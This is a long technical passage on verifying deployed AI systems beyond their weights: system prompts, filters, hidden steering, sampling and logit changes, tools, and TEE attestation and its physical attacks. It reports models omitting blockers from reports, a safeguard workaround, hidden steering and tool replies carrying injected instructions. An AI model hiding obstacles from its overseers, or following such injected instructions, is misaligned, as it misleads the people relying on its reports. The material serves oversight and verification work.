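Settings outside the weights can also reduce a fault. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from the same month, reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file (see also the section "Blocker Deception" in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. Developers who use the same weights in another program without those instructions will probably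 see more of them.

An answer depends on many inputs:

answer = f(weights, system prompt, conversation, retrieved text and memory, tools, filters, steering, sampling settings, random numbers)

A matching weight hash fixes only the first.

| Input | What it can change | Where it sits | Can a TEE measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Rules, tone, topics to raise or avoid | Text before the user's message | Yes, as a file or as the finished text of each request |
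| Filters | Which answers reach the user, and which model writes them | Separate models before or after the main one | Yes, if they run on an attested machine |
| Steering | Almost any tendency of the model | Numbers added to its internal values or word scores | Yes, but steering that varies by user needs a record for each request |
| Sampling settings | How often unlikely words appear | The last step before each word | Yes, for each request |
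| Tools and permissions | What the model can do besides write text | Programs that carry out its requests | Only for programs on an attested machine |
| Retrieved text and memory | The facts and instructions the model reads | Added to the conversation | Only after retrieval |

### System prompts

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on X, went badly wrong twice in 2025 because of its instructions. In May it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and changed the prompt without authorisation to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts, tighten the review and have staff monitor the bot around the clock.

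In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, including some that praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot that put outdated instructions into use for 16 hours. One instruction told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

By xAI's account, a hash of Grok's weights would have matched throughout both incidents. Publishing the prompts helps outsiders a little, but it shows only which prompts xAI says it uses. A serving machine that rejected any prompt without a second person's signature would have helped more in May, because whoever made the edit would have needed an accomplice. It would probably not have helped in July, because that change was the company's own update and would have been properly signed. Only a test of the new instructions could have exposed the problem.

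The July incident also shows why hashing the prompt file isn't enough. If other code can add text to the prompt, the server has to hash the complete text that the model receives.

### Filters and hidden steering

Fable 5's main filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for signs of misuse. When one flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Fable notifies the user. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but it applied to most questions about biology and chemistry.

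The launch version also had a safeguard that users couldn't see. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the passage from Fable's system card on his blog. If a user seemed to be developing a frontier language model, Fable would not switch to another model. Anthropic would make its help less effective by one of these methods:

- **Prompt modification** changes the text the model reads.
- **A steering vector** is a list of numbers that the server adds to the model's internal values as it runs, to push its behaviour in some direction.
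- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** can add an adapter to the model.

An adapter, a steering vector or code that rewrites prompts can change a model's behaviour without changing its base weights. A complete manifest would list the adapter, but the inspector would have to know to look for the other two.

After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and told WIRED, in a statement Willison reproduced, that it would make the safeguard visible. Fable now hands these requests to Opus 4.8 too. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that the hidden version seemed to contradict Claude's constitution, the document Anthropic trains the model to follow, which asks Claude to be open about any way it isn't helping fully. It also argues that a company could apply hidden steering to one political party or even one person, and withdraw it quickly. Anthropic did disclose its safeguard, though only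 deep in a long document, but another company might not.

Filters also change much faster than weights. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both models because Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the remedy, a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August. Counting the switch to a visible safeguard, the filters changed three times in about two months. A hash of the base weights would have stayed the same throughout, even though the government had based its decision about who could use the model on the safeguards.

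Users can easily mistake such a change for a new model. paddo (2026) recalls in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that people thought Fable 5 had become less capable when it returned in July, until an outside benchmarking group traced the difference to a classifier that was handing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. For the next version, Anthropic published scores for both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, because the cybersecurity safeguards interfered with unrelated tasks.

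An inspector also has to test what happens after a filter acts. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of version 5.1 ran on the fallback model. A certificate for Fable's weights would not cover those answers.

### Temperature and word scores

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of one) a score, and the server turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature, T, controls how strongly the scores count:

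p_i = e^(s_i/T) / Σ_j e^(s_j/T)

Here s_i is the score of option i. Suppose there are only three options, with scores of 2, 1 and 0:

| Option | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| B | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| C | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

The weights produce the same scores in every column. But if A and B begin refusals and C begins a harmful answer, a user who tries ten times has a 15% chance of seeing C at least once at T = 0.5, 61% at T = 1 and 87% at T = 2. An inspector who tested only at a low temperature could easily miss the harmful answer.

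Settings also interact. Many services use top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely options until their combined probability reaches a threshold and drops the rest. With a threshold of 90% and T = 1, A and B together reach 91.0%, so C never appears. At T = 2, they reach only 81.4%, so C appears 18.6% of the time. This assumes that the server applies the temperature first, as is common. Approving each setting separately could therefore miss a bad combination.

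A server can also change the scores directly. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, writes this as

z′ = z + λs

where z is the model's score for a token, s is an adjustment from some outside rule and λ is its strength. Adding 2 to C's score in the example raises its probability at T = 1 from 9.0% to 42.2%.

If the model gives a token probability P and the provider wants it to have probability Q, adding log(Q/P) to the token's score produces exactly Q. Camargo's proof requires only that P isn't zero wherever Q isn't, which always holds because the formula above never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. In principle, a provider could load the inspected weights on an attested machine and still give the answers a completely different model would give.

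This would be a poor way to save money, because working out the right adjustments would usually mean running the other model as well. It makes more sense as a way to influence people. Camargo describes a provider that secretly makes its assistant a little more likely to recommend a sponsor's product, and another that steers users more strongly when their profiles suggest they are easy to persuade. The paper is theoretical, and Camargo doesn't claim that any major provider does either.

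Watermarking is a harmless example of changing this step after an inspection. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that when several words would do equally well, the sampling code normally picks one using a random number. With the watermark, it uses a secret key and the preceding few words instead, so anyone with the key can later test whether Claude probably wrote a text. Each word's probability stays the same. Anthropic is also adding the watermark to models it released before August 2026, so their sampling code will change while their weights do not.

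Other watermarks change the probabilities. Camargo describes a scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues that favours one set of words over the rest. An inspector should therefore examine the watermarking code rather than accept the provider's note that it has added a watermark. For a method like Anthropic's, a short comparison of answers before and after the change is probably enough.

### Faults in the serving code

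Serving code can also change answers by accident. In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three bugs that had made Claude's answers worse over the previous weeks:

1. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer conversations. This affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load.
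2. From 25 August, a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should hardly ever appear. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
3. A change to the code that selects tokens, released the same day, exposed a hidden bug in the compiler for those chips. The server sometimes dropped the most likely token altogether.

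The third bug can do more damage than a badly chosen temperature. In the earlier example, dropping A at T = 1 raises C's probability from 9.0% to 26.9%.

Anthropic attributes all three to its infrastructure, and checking a hash of the weights would have detected none of them. A full attestation report would have shown that the token-selection code had changed on 25 August, but not that the change was harmful. If a verifier had already approved the new version, the report would have matched what it expected.

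The best protection is to inspect the compiled program on the kind of chip that will serve users. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon, NVIDIA and Google chips, and an inspector that tested only on NVIDIA GPUs could not have found a bug in Google's compiler. The inspector could approve one manifest for each type of chip and run the same short set of tests on each type.

### Tools and permissions

A model with no tools can only write text. If the provider connects it to a mailbox, the same text can become a sent email. Suppose an inspector approves an assistant that sometimes writes a wrong file name, a small nuisance if a person reads the answer first. If the provider later lets the assistant delete files, the same mistake can delete the wrong file. The model's weights and error rate haven't changed, but this is no longer the system the inspector examined.

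Tools also make models more capable, by an amount that is hard to predict. When Anthropic let Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 keep notes in files while playing the card game *Slay the Spire*, the notes improved Fable's performance three times as much as Opus's. With protein-design software and no human help, Mythos 5 matched or beat skilled human operators, and it produced strong drug candidates for nine of the 14 proteins it worked on. An inspector who tested Mythos without that software would have learned little about what it could do with it.

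The inspector should record at least these parts of each tool:

- the description that tells the model what the tool does, because a change of wording can change when the model uses it;
- the program that carries out the request;
- the permissions, such as which files it may open, which addresses it may contact, how much money it may spend and whether a person has to approve each action.

Tool permissions are the easiest to overlook because a provider can widen them without changing the tool's code or description. A provider should treat any new tool or wider permission as a change to the inspected system, even if every other hash still matches.

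### Where to record each setting

The right way to record a setting depends mostly on how often it changes.

| Setting | Remedy | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: a stable system prompt, tool programs, token-selection code | Include it in the measurement | The measurement matches the reference value |
| Chosen for each request: temperature, top-p, tools used, retrieved text | Include it in the receipt | The values match the request and lie within the approved range |
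| Changed often: safety classifiers, prompt wording, block lists | Enter each version in a signed public log | The version in use is in the log and still valid |
| Too variable to list: combinations of tools, web addresses | Set limits that the measured code enforces | A reviewer has read the code that enforces them |

Measuring everything would be safest, but this is impractical for filters because each new version would need a new reference value and probably a restart of every machine. The receipts described earlier, from *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, need more fields because they leave out the temperature and the tools.

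That design does handle filters well. One extra model checks each answer for private information, and another rewrites any answer that the first one flags. The TEE signs a separate statement for each:

σ_monitor = Sign(H(monitor model, σ_answer, verdict), nonce)

σ_rewrite = Sign(H(rewriting model, σ_answer, new text), nonce)

Both contain the receipt for the original answer. A verifier can therefore see that a filter changed the text and which filter did it, without seeing the original. For Fable, a similar statement could name the classifier that acted and the model that answered instead.

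Camargo proposes a broader commitment:

R = Sign_K(H(θ), H(I), H(S), H(C), t)

Here θ is the weights, I the inference policy (the rules for steering and filtering), S the sampler settings, C the serving code and t the time. The paper also suggests a deployment manifest with hashes of the weights, system prompt, retrieval set-up, activation steering (changes to the model's internal values), adjustments to token scores, and sampler. Authorised auditors could use it to check whether any of these changed between the evaluation and the release, without the provider having to publish the contents.

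The signed commitment leaves out the system prompt and the retrieval set-up, the manifest leaves out the serving code and the time, and neither includes tools. A provider should combine the two lists and add the verifier's nonce and the tools with their permissions.

A matching policy hash shows that everyone is subject to the same rules, but those rules can still treat people differently. For example, if the policy contains a rule that steers users in one country towards a certain opinion, users everywhere still see the same hash. Someone independent therefore has to read the policy, and each receipt should record which of its rules applied.

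For settings that change often, a log could work as follows:

1. The provider sends the inspector a new prompt or classifier.
2. The inspector runs a short set of tests and signs the new version's hash with an expiry date.
3. The provider enters the signed hash in a public log, and the log's operator returns a signed proof of the entry.
4. The measured server code checks both signatures and the date, and refuses to load the new version if any check fails.
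5. The server adds the version's hash to every receipt.

A provider that discovers an attack may not be able to wait for steps 1 and 2. The measured code could let it load an emergency filter at once, as long as the filter can only block a request or pass it to another approved model. The inspector could then review the filter within a few days. This exception has a drawback even when the provider is honest, since a new filter may flag more harmless requests, as Anthropic's new classifier did. But the provider could not use it to dictate what a model says.

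Limits in the code are useful because the possible combinations multiply quickly. A service with ten optional tools has 1,024 possible sets of tools. A choice of five prompt versions and three classifiers raises that to 15,360 different systems, more than anyone will inspect. Code that caps the temperature, forbids adjustments to token scores and permits only listed web addresses rules out many dangerous combinations at once, and a reviewer has to read it only once per version.

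### WhatsApp's prompt log

WhatsApp's message summaries, part of the private AI service that Trail of Bits audited, already use a log of this kind. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate 115-person-day review by NCC Group, another security firm. One model writes the summary and a second checks that it meets Meta's standards, each in its own TEE. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, keeps public logs of the approved TEE images and of hashes of the models' prompts, so Meta can't secretly rewrite the logs without Cloudflare's help.

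The reviewers found that users' apps did not check whether the proof for a TEE image was recent. An attacker could have kept using an old image with known security holes indefinitely, because it had once been in the log. Meta fixed this. Prompts carry the same risk, since a provider could return to a version it had withdrawn for good reason. The log therefore needs expiry dates for its entries or a list of withdrawn versions.

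Meta's service also makes it hard to give one particular person a different prompt, because a relay run by another company, Fastly, passes on each request without telling Meta who sent it. Each request does include the device's locale, so Meta could still treat countries differently.

The log holds hashes, so outsiders can see that a prompt has changed but not what it now contains. Bakos Lang and colleagues read the prompt templates themselves but conclude that users still have to trust Meta not to hide malicious behaviour in parts that aren't open source. The arrangement is also easier for WhatsApp than for a general assistant, because its service does one narrow job and needs few prompts.

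### What nobody can fix in advance

Some inputs don't exist yet when the inspector does its work, and others have to stay secret.

A secret system prompt is the easiest of these to handle. The provider can show it to the inspector in confidence and publish a salted hash. Users then know that the prompt is the one the inspector read, although they must trust the inspector that it is acceptable. If the provider keeps the prompt secret only because people might use it to bypass safeguards, it could publish old versions after a few months so that outsiders can check the inspector's judgement.

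Personal memory is harder to inspect because many assistants store facts about a user and add them to later conversations, so each user's model reads different text. An inspector can approve the code that stores and selects memories, but it can't and shouldn't read everyone's memories. The receipt could include a hash of the memory text, and the app could show the user that text in full. Only she can say whether it is accurate, and if she looked, she would notice a line that someone else had added. Memory also conflicts with WhatsApp's method, because a provider that doesn't know who is asking has no memories to add.

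When the model reads live web pages, a receipt can record a hash of each one. The measured code should itself open the encrypted connection to the website, because otherwise the host could change the page on the way. But the provider may also run the search engine that chose those pages, and a receipt can't show which ones it left out. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* solves this problem for a private database by having the model read every record, in a fixed order, for every query, and signing a statement that it did so. This worked in tests with 1,000 passages, but the web is far too large to read in full for every query.

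Outside tool servers are probably the hardest case. If an assistant books flights through an airline's server, the attested machine has access only to the request it sends and the reply it gets. The airline can change its software at any time, and the reply may contain instructions that the model then follows. The airline could attest its own server, but few outside companies are likely to do that for every AI service that uses them. It is more realistic to limit the damage by recording each request and reply in the receipt, restricting what the model may do after reading outside text, and asking users before any step they can't undo.

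Limits like these work only if the machine enforces them completely. The WhatsApp reviewers found that the confidential virtual machine set up network connections that the host offered but the service didn't need. Private data could have left through them, regardless of the official list of permitted destinations. Meta fixed this too.

### Inspect the whole system, or the model across a range of settings?

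The main argument for inspecting the whole system is that nobody uses the weights on their own. Camargo argues that audits should move from models to deployed systems because the same weights can behave differently across regions, price levels and dates. Forethought wants companies to publish "system specs" that cover the entire deployment, and expects outside verification to follow later. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation took a similar approach with Fable 5, testing both the old and the new safeguards.

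However, a result for a whole system goes out of date quickly. An inspection of Fable 5 in June would have described safeguards that Anthropic had replaced by the end of the month. It would also have been of little use for judging Mythos 5, or what a thief could do with stolen weights and no safeguards.

The alternative is to test the model across a stated range of settings: at several temperatures, with and without a system prompt, with the filters off, and with the most powerful tools the provider intends to allow. The results stay valid as long as the weights don't change, and to some extent they carry over between products that use the same model. Anthropic measured misaligned behaviour, such as deception, in Mythos 5 and concluded that Fable 5 would show a similar level because the underlying model is the same. That seems reasonable for the model's own tendencies, although hidden steering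 could undermine it.

But testing the ends of a range doesn't guarantee how the model will behave in the middle, as the top-p example suggests, and no inspector can foresee every tool. A test with the filters off can also be too harsh. A regulator might refuse to approve weights with Mythos-level hacking skills, even though a version with strong safeguards could be safe enough for the public.

An inspector certifying a model's dangerous capabilities or its own tendencies should test it with the filters off, across a wide range of system prompts, sampling settings and tools, because filters can fail and someone who steals the weights won't use them. A claim about what ordinary users can get from the service requires testing the complete system, then repeating a shorter version of the tests whenever a filter, prompt or tool changes.

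In both cases, the certificate has to state the settings. The property certificate described earlier, which ties a configuration S₀ to a property P, would gain one more term:

cert = Sign(sk_TTP; S₀, E, P)

E is the range of settings for which the finding holds, such as temperatures from 0 to 1, a named list of tools and any classifier that the inspector has signed. The user's software can compare the settings in each receipt with E. If someone raises the temperature to 2 or connects a tool that is not on the list, the weights' hash will still match, but the software can warn the user that the certificate does not cover the answer.

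## When the party that owns the machines wants to cheat

The certificates, receipts and logs described so far all depend on keys inside the serving machine's chips. A user who checks them no longer has to take the provider's word, but she has to trust the chipmaker and everyone who can open the machine. Imamura acknowledges that the design relies on the chip vendor's keys and that the protocol's analysis leaves out physical attacks.

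When a provider rents machines from a large cloud company, it is usually reasonable to trust the chip maker and the cloud company instead of the provider, because neither gains much by helping the provider cheat. This may not be reasonable between states, because the host may be the party under inspection and the chip maker may answer to the host's government.

### What the 2025 attacks established

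In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, someone with physical access to a server and equipment costing under $1,000 could extract secret keys from the latest Intel and AMD TEEs, including keys that sign attestation reports. Because NVIDIA's GPU attestation relies on a confidential virtual machine on one of those processors, the researchers showed that AI workloads running without any TEE protection could also pass GPU attestation.

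A stolen attestation key undermines every check that depends on it. In the exchange described earlier, the verifier receives the report A = Sign(M ‖ nonce ‖ timestamp). Whoever holds the key can put the approved measurement in M, add the verifier's fresh nonce and produce a valid signature. The verifier then can't rely on the committed weights, the filter log or the receipts, because its only reason to trust them is the report.

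One stolen key could also sign for many unprotected machines. The chip maker's certificate ties each key to a particular processor, so a verifier that records processor identifiers might notice one that seems to answer more requests than a single server could. That limits how many machines can use the same key unnoticed, but it doesn't show that the key was stolen.

Intel and AMD don't regard these physical attacks as faults they have to fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Both companies sell TEEs mainly for guarded data centres, so the position is defensible for their usual customers. AMD sometimes goes further. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from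 December 2025 that the company issued as an extra precaution against a different flaw that also requires physical access.

Newer processors don't yet solve the problem. Intel lists its 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 among the platforms the research covers. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that a real fix requires changing the processor's memory-encryption hardware, and considers it unrealistic to wait for that change. An older Intel TEE for consumer machines resisted this class of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance. A fix therefore looks technically possible, but getting ordinary customers to accept a slower chip may be harder.

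A newer GPU doesn't help by itself, because Hopper and Blackwell GPUs both require an Intel or AMD processor with TEE support (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). NVIDIA's current documentation also covers its own processors, which could remove Intel and AMD from the chain. The 2025 results concern Intel and AMD hardware, so they don't show how well NVIDIA's would hold up.

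The same documentation describes a mode for AI labs with dedicated machines that keeps the infrastructure owner out but still trusts the lab's own host software and administrators. This is useful to a lab that wants protection from the infrastructure owner, but a regulator worried about the lab itself should reject reports from machines in this mode.

### Proving who looks after the machine

These attacks require physical access to the machine, so one indirect defence is to prove that it is in a secure location. An ordinary attestation report identifies the chip and the software but doesn't show where the machine is or who runs it.

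Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, propose Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which uses a second security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). In its simpler form it works like this:

1. The cloud company certifies a key belonging to the TPM or to a virtual TPM.
2. The TPM records measurements as the confidential virtual machine starts.
3. The virtual machine collects an attestation report from the processor and a signed statement from the TPM.
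4. The verifier compares the two. Several measurements appear in both, so a mismatch suggests that they came from different machines.

Two machines with identical software could still produce identical measurements. For customers who rent a whole physical server, DCEA therefore adds a stronger link by including a hash of the TPM-side signing key in the processor's report. The physical TPM releases that key only if the host's software started in an approved state. Rezabek and colleagues built this on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX and proved that it withstands malicious host software. AMD's processors lack the registers it needs.

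The proof assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a disinterested third party, reasoning that a cloud company would lose more in reputation and future revenue from a physical attack than it could gain. The TPM also needs protection. The Trusted Computing Group's draft *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026) covers defending the link between that chip and the main processor.

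Sakurai's TEE Anchor doesn't need the second chip. Every current server TEE gives its processor a unique identifier. The organisation that runs the machine signs a certificate for that identifier, and the verifier checks that the same identifier appears in the evidence from the chip maker. A key stolen from a processor elsewhere doesn't help an attacker, because its vendor certificate carries the wrong identifier. The extra check took about 5.2 milliseconds on Intel TDX, compared with the roughly 300 milliseconds Sakurai cites for a statement from a virtual TPM and 550 for one from a physical TPM.

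Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, define an endorsement as a signed statement that a given machine belongs to a named owner. Either the owner, a cloud company or a fleet manager signs it, rather than Intel. The draft warns that an endorsement is only as trustworthy as its signer. Intel's tool makes endorsements valid for five years by default, and the draft has no built-in way to revoke an individual endorsement, so a treaty would need much shorter validity periods.

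| Defence | What it adds | Whom the verifier must trust besides the chip maker |
|---|---|---|
| DCEA | A signed statement from a second chip | The cloud company that certifies the TPM and guards the building |
| TEE Anchor | A certificate for each processor | The organisation that signs it and guards the machine |
| Intel's ownership endorsements | A signed statement of who owns the machine | The signer, and whoever guards the machine |
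| AMD's keys for cloud companies | A signing key reserved for one registered cloud company | That cloud company |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | A shared register of processors and their locations | The members who witness and approve each entry |

These defences work well against a cloud company's customer who cheats. Suppose a start-up says it runs an approved model on Google Cloud but runs a cheaper one on a server in its own office, and forges the reports with a key from that server. If Google signs certificates for its processors, the start-up can't produce one for the office server, so the fraud fails.

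The cloud company, or the state that controls it, could cheat by signing a genuine certificate for its own processor, then opening the machine and taking the key. Sakurai's threat model explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's machines. Reputation also offers little protection against an intelligence service, which has no customers to lose.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance is the partial exception in the table. Sakurai writes that several independent organisations keep the register together, and that registering a machine can require in-person witnessing by members, tamper-evident radio tags and a majority vote. Sakurai counts this as a burden that TEE Anchor avoids. It seems worthwhile for two rivals, since someone other than the owner sees the machine in person.

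### Letting an inspector sign instead

Intel's draft would also allow a better arrangement for treaties, although Bronk and colleagues don't propose it. The party that signs an endorsement can be different from the owner. An inspectorate could therefore sign, after a visit along these lines:

1. Inspectors watch the operator perform a factory reset, which gives an Intel platform a new identity.
2. They record that identity and confirm that it belongs to the machine in front of them.
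3. They close the server with tamper-evident seals.
4. They sign an endorsement that expires within weeks, and renew it only after checking the seals.

The reset matters because someone might have taken a key before the inspectors arrived. Reports signed with that key would carry the old identity, which has no endorsement. The seals matter because an attacker needs to open the machine only once to copy the key, and inspectors who come back later can't tell from its reports whether that has happened.

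This would make ownership endorsements useful against an untrusted host, but their value would then depend mainly on the seals. A state can spend far more than $1,000 on defeating a seal, so inspectors would also want cameras or a permanent presence. Sakurai lists owner-resettable identifiers as future work for TEE Anchor, so the procedure wouldn't yet work on other vendors' processors.

### Moving the model to neutral ground

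A third party could run the machines instead, for example a company in a country that both sides trust. Neither side could then open the servers, and the ordinary attestation report would regain most of its value.

The developer would also have to trust that host. Sakurai notes that the physical attacks expose a TEE's memory, which during use may hold secrets the developer wants to protect. A neutral host that could forge reports might also be able to steal the model. Both rivals would need rights to inspect the site, so seals and inspectors would again be needed, though at fewer places.

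Capacity is the other difficulty. A neutral site could plausibly serve one approved model to a regulator or a few government users, but hosting a service with hundreds of millions of users there would mean moving much of a company's computing power abroad. No government is likely to put a military model there.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) consider trusted third parties in general in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, and judge it extremely difficult to find or create one that all major powers would accept. Neutral hosting therefore looks more practical for a small verification site than for the service itself. Baker and colleagues say such sites still need to be built, and describe them as small clusters that both parties can physically secure together and use to re-run parts of a declared workload.

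### What a chip maker could be made to do

Even a perfectly sealed machine signs its report with a key that a company vouches for. Intel issues the certificates for its processors' keys. NVIDIA controls both the key fused into each of its GPUs and the firmware. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

A government with authority over one of these companies could try to compel it to:

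- certify a key that isn't inside a genuine chip, so that ordinary software could sign false reports;
- sign firmware that reports the approved measurement whatever the machine loads;
- refuse or withdraw certificates, so that a rival's honest machines fail their checks.

A country's law may not permit such an order, but a rival's inspector couldn't safely rely on that. Discovery would badly damage the chip maker's business, which deters widespread abuse but is a weaker deterrent against showing one false certificate to one foreign inspector. DCEA gives no protection here, because Rezabek and colleagues accept the processor vendor's keys as a single root of trust and leave backdoors in its microcode out of scope.

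Someone other than the chip maker could issue the certificates. A specification from the Open Compute Project, with contributors from AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom, describes a "PKI owner" that issues device identity certificates under its own root key. If an inspectorate took that role, a government could no longer create a false machine by ordering the chip maker to certify one. The inspectorate would still depend on the maker's firmware and circuits.

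Baker and colleagues suggest checking the circuits by scanning a chip's physical layout and comparing it with the published design. They list this as an open research problem. The maker would also have to disclose the design, and NVIDIA and Huawei would both have strong reasons to refuse.

### NVIDIA on one side, Huawei on the other

If the United States and China inspected each other, the value of an attestation report would depend on both who made the chips and who held them.

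| Machine | Inspector from | What the inspector has to worry about |
|---|---|---|
| In China, with NVIDIA GPUs | The United States | The host may extract keys |
| In China, with Huawei chips | The United States | The host may extract keys, and its government may influence the signer |
| In the United States, with NVIDIA GPUs | China | The host may extract keys, and its government may influence the signer |

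An American inspector is better placed in the first row than in the second, because a company in the inspector's own country vouches for the chips. China would have the opposite concern about relying on American chips, because Washington might get their certificates withdrawn. As Chinese developers move to Huawei's hardware, each side ends up asking the other to trust a signature from its own national supplier.

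Huawei documents remote attestation for its Kunpeng server processors, but there is little documentation of it for its Ascend AI accelerators. Kunpeng's *Remote Attestation of TAs* explains that the processor protects an identity key that only the trusted execution environment's operating system can use. Kunpeng's *Change Description* covers an earlier release that added attestation of container images, encrypted memory and direct connections from confidential virtual machines to devices such as GPUs. A separate Kunpeng guide describes attestation of whole virtual machines on the newer Kunpeng 950.

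Kunpeng's *Feature Updates* for BoostKit 26.0.RC1 announces that confidential containers can now run inference on a single Ascend card. The notes don't mention a report signed by the Ascend chip itself, and without one a verifier would need some other proof that the attested processor is connected to a genuine accelerator. NVIDIA had the same single-chip limit in 2024 and now supports eight GPUs, so Huawei appears to be about two years behind on this feature.

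Better Ascend attestation would help Huawei's customers more than it would help an American inspector. The physical and political objections to NVIDIA's attestation would apply to it too.

### Why two signatures can be weaker than one

Requiring attestation from several vendors' hardware may help, depending on how the attestations are arranged. A server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU already produces two reports, but the verifier depends on both, and TEE.fail showed that a failure on the processor's side could defeat the GPU's attestation.

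Suppose each vendor's part has an independent 10% chance of being compromised. If the proof needs both parts to be sound, it fails with probability 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If either part could expose the cheat on its own, the proof fails only when both are compromised, with probability 0.1² = 1%.

To get the lower figure, each side needs its own device that separately observes the same workload. For example, an American-made GPU could sign a report while a Chinese-made monitor checked the traffic around it. An alarm from either would be enough to trigger an inspection. The two devices must not share keys or suppliers. Intel and NVIDIA don't count as independent for a Chinese inspector, because one government has authority over both. Two devices also don't count as independent if the host could defeat both with the same physical attack.

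Nobody has yet built a monitor that both the United States and China accept, and combining existing trusted execution environments (TEEs) won't produce one.

### Devices that both sides can inspect

Baker and colleagues propose six largely separate layers of verification so that a treaty doesn't depend on the chips alone. One uses security features on the AI chips. Two use devices outside the chips. Network taps intercept data moving between chips, and analogue sensors measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies.

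A network tap could collect traffic inside a cluster and check it against the workload the host declared. If the host said its chips were serving the inspected model, it would need to explain any traffic that didn't fit that model. Both sides could vet the tap. Some versions could be added to existing machines, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware next to the chips. Researchers still have to work out how to show from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared workload.

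Power meters are simpler, but they can't identify a model. They help inspectors estimate a site's total computing. Trusted machines elsewhere would re-run samples of the declared work, and the inspectors would look for computing that the site hadn't declared.

Baker and colleagues limit their scope to operations that use thousands of high-end chips for months, but a single eight-GPU machine could be enough to give a small group of users a different model. These verification layers are better suited to catching a large hidden training run or a mass deployment than one diverted conversation.

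Petrie and colleagues propose hardware, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), that would give more direct evidence about the weights. A tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip, all its memory and a "guarantee processor", through which all data going in and out must pass. That processor can sign claims about what the chip has run, and could restrict a model to approved devices with particular safeguards.

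If someone tampers with the enclosure, it erases the secrets inside, including the signing key, and it can also be set to disable the AI chip permanently. Putting the memory inside the enclosure addresses a weakness of current servers, where the host can reach components that handle the TEE's data. To persuade rival states, the whole design would be open source, and all parties would monitor the supply chain for the enclosures and guarantee processors.

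Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could require an update, perhaps every three months, and stop the AI chip if the owner doesn't install it. Whoever controlled the updates could then switch off a rival's data centres. Petrie and colleagues would allow a quorum of states to control the rules, and Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action. A version that only signs claims and can't stop the chip would probably be easier to negotiate.

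### How much is ready

The defences that companies can use soonest are the ones that trust the host. Those that rival states need are mostly still designs.

| Measure | State of the work | Main thing missing |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's ownership endorsements | Draft of July 2026 and open-source tools | A trusted signer and short validity periods |
| TEE Anchor | Open-source prototype, September 2026 | Use in real data centres, and tests on production Arm hardware |
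| DCEA | Prototype on Google Cloud servers | Support beyond Intel, and an honest data centre |
| Neutral verification site | Existing hardware could run a small one | A host and a security plan that both sides accept |
| Network taps and analogue sensors | Research designs from 2025 | Suitable devices and tested methods of analysis |
| FlexHEG | Research designs from 2025 | An enclosure that withstands a state, and adoption in leading chips |
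| On-site inspectors and whistleblower programmes | Long-established methods in other fields | Political agreement and access |

Baker and colleagues expect a state to be able to get round the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible but warn that early ones may compromise on security. Both judgements seem right, and they are reasons to rely on people first. Inspectors can check seals and serial numbers with little new technology, and a host that plans to falsify reports has to worry that one of its engineers will reveal it, though less so in a country where whistleblowers face prison.

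### A verdict for each adversary

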